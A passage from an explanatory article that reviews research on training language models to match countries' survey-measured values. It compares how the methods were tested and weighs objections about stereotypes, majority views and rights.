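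Zhu and colleagues also tested eight countries that were not in the training data, including Nigeria, Iran and Vietnam. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percent for the 8B model and by 16.2 percent for the smallest one. The researchers conclude that personal characteristics shape values in similar ways across borders. The gains are good evidence that some of the training carries over to new countries, but a model could achieve them by learning how age or religion affects answers everywhere, without learning what distinguishes Iran from Nigeria.

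One of the paper's examples shows why the country still matters. When asked whether an educated, non-religious Chinese woman wants to make her parents proud, the untrained model predicted that she would reject her family's expectations. The trained model answered correctly by taking Confucian tradition into account.

### What the tests covered

The studies leave different gaps.

| Method | Countries not used in training | Questions from outside the training survey | Free text | Separation between countries |
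|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureSPA | No | No | No | Yes, by correlating similarities |
| CultureRL | No | Yes | Yes, judged by GPT-4o | No |
| Targeted fine-tuning | Yes | No, but on a new subject | No | No |
| Activation steering | Does not apply, as the directions name no country | No, only dilemmas based on the survey | No | No, only between the two axes |
| DVMap | Yes, eight | No, but on new kinds of values | No | No |

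None of the five methods passed all four kinds of test, and only one study measured separation, using only countries its method had trained on. None of the studies reports a spread ratio or silhouettes for cultural zones, so they can't show whether training reduced compression or overlap. All five methods were tested on small models with at most 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), while the leading models already show little compression on most of the value map.

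A stronger test would be to train a model on some countries and ask it about pairs of similar countries left out of the training, such as Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Researchers could then compare the differences between its answers for the two countries with the differences found in a survey not used in training.

### Objections to matching national averages

Four of the five methods treat a closer match with survey answers as an improvement. Critics object that a country's average, or its most common answer, can describe its people poorly. CultureRL is an extreme case because it turns the most common answer into a norm. If 55 percent of a country's people agree with a statement, the model loses a point for expressing the view of the other 45 percent.

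People within a country disagree substantially. On nearly half of the survey questions that Zhu and colleagues analysed for the United States, Americans were at least as divided as in a nearly even split between three answers.

The European study by Wightman and colleagues helps to show how much a country's name can and can't tell a model. They calculated how much of the variation in people's alignment scores, which measure how closely a model's answers match each person's, could be predicted from different kinds of information:

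| Information about the person | Share of variation explained, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% to 27.8% |
| Country and 15 social characteristics | 27.8% to 42.8% |

Country alone explained at least about as much of the variation in how well people match models as the 15 social characteristics combined, which included education, income, religion and occupation. Demographic detail therefore can't replace the country. Even with both, more than half of the variation remained unexplained, so a model that knows a person's country and social position still can't reliably infer their opinions. These figures are only a rough guide to how values vary, because they don't measure people's values directly.

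For most models, country mattered less on Schwartz's basic values than on the full set of questions. Wightman and colleagues relate this to a dispute among survey researchers. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) argued that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) argued that nations are powerful cultural units. The European results give each side some support, depending on the questions.

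A second objection is that matching averages can harden stereotypes. One PRISM question is whether someone who has completely cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. CultureRL's model for Iraq answered yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. Zhao and colleagues present this answer as a success, and it reflects the survey. But a person who asks this question may already have rejected the majority view, perhaps for good reasons. The fine-tuned model acknowledged that the person might feel conflicted, and that reply seems more useful to them.

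The most serious objection to rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority is that this could train it to argue against the rights of gay people or women in the places where they have the least protection. In some countries, most people say that homosexuality is never justifiable, and some respondents accept wife-beating. Surveys of what people think don't settle how a model should treat them.

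### Describing values without endorsing them

The main reply is that describing a culture's values and endorsing them are different tasks. If a user asks what most Egyptians think about divorce, the survey is the right standard, and an answer closer to Danish opinion is wrong. But the national average is at most background information for an Egyptian who asks whether to get a divorce. A model can accurately report that most people in a country condemn homosexuality without condemning a gay user.

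Some evidence suggests that models can recognise other people's values without adopting them. Dierking and colleagues trained a model to recognise which action fitted an opposing value, and it largely kept its own default preference. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking a model to predict people's answers usually worked better than asking it to play someone from their country. CultureRL, however, rewards the model for expressing the majority's view as its own, which blurs the distinction.

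A good description should also include disagreement. "About 60 percent agree, and younger people are less likely to" is more accurate than a single national opinion, and readers are less likely to conclude from it that everyone in the country thinks alike. DVMap is a step toward this because it gives different answers for different people, but it can also produce narrower stereotypes, such as what a poor, religious, older Brazilian man must think.

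The distinction does not settle every case, because advice often depends on describing what relatives or employers will expect, and an adviser has to decide how much weight to give those expectations. A developer also can't avoid the problem by leaving the model as it is, because its default answers already favour some cultures' values.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, make a similar point about countries that build their own models. They argue that a country without its own written principles is likely to inherit those of the leading AI companies. Using Denmark as their example, they propose that citizens help to write and revise the principles, and that each one has one of three labels:

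- **Settled:** people agree on it, or it rests on human rights.
- **Contested:** informed people still disagree about values, and the disagreement follows social groups. The document records the minority's version alongside the main one, with equal standing.
- **Underdetermined:** the document deliberately leaves the matter open, for example where the laws of different countries conflict.

When a principle is contested, a model could present several reasonable positions, follow the main version by default, or leave the decision to a person. This partly answers the objection about averages, because minority views stay in the document. It also protects rights from majority opinion by treating them as settled from the start.

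But in a country where most people reject some of those rights, the principles would take precedence over the survey, and someone would have to decide which rights count. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the process makes such choices before any citizen takes part. They have only simulated the drafting process and did not train a model on the result. In the simulation, the document stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith. Training a Danish model to follow such principles would not improve its descriptions of Egypt, because the principles only govern how the model behaves.
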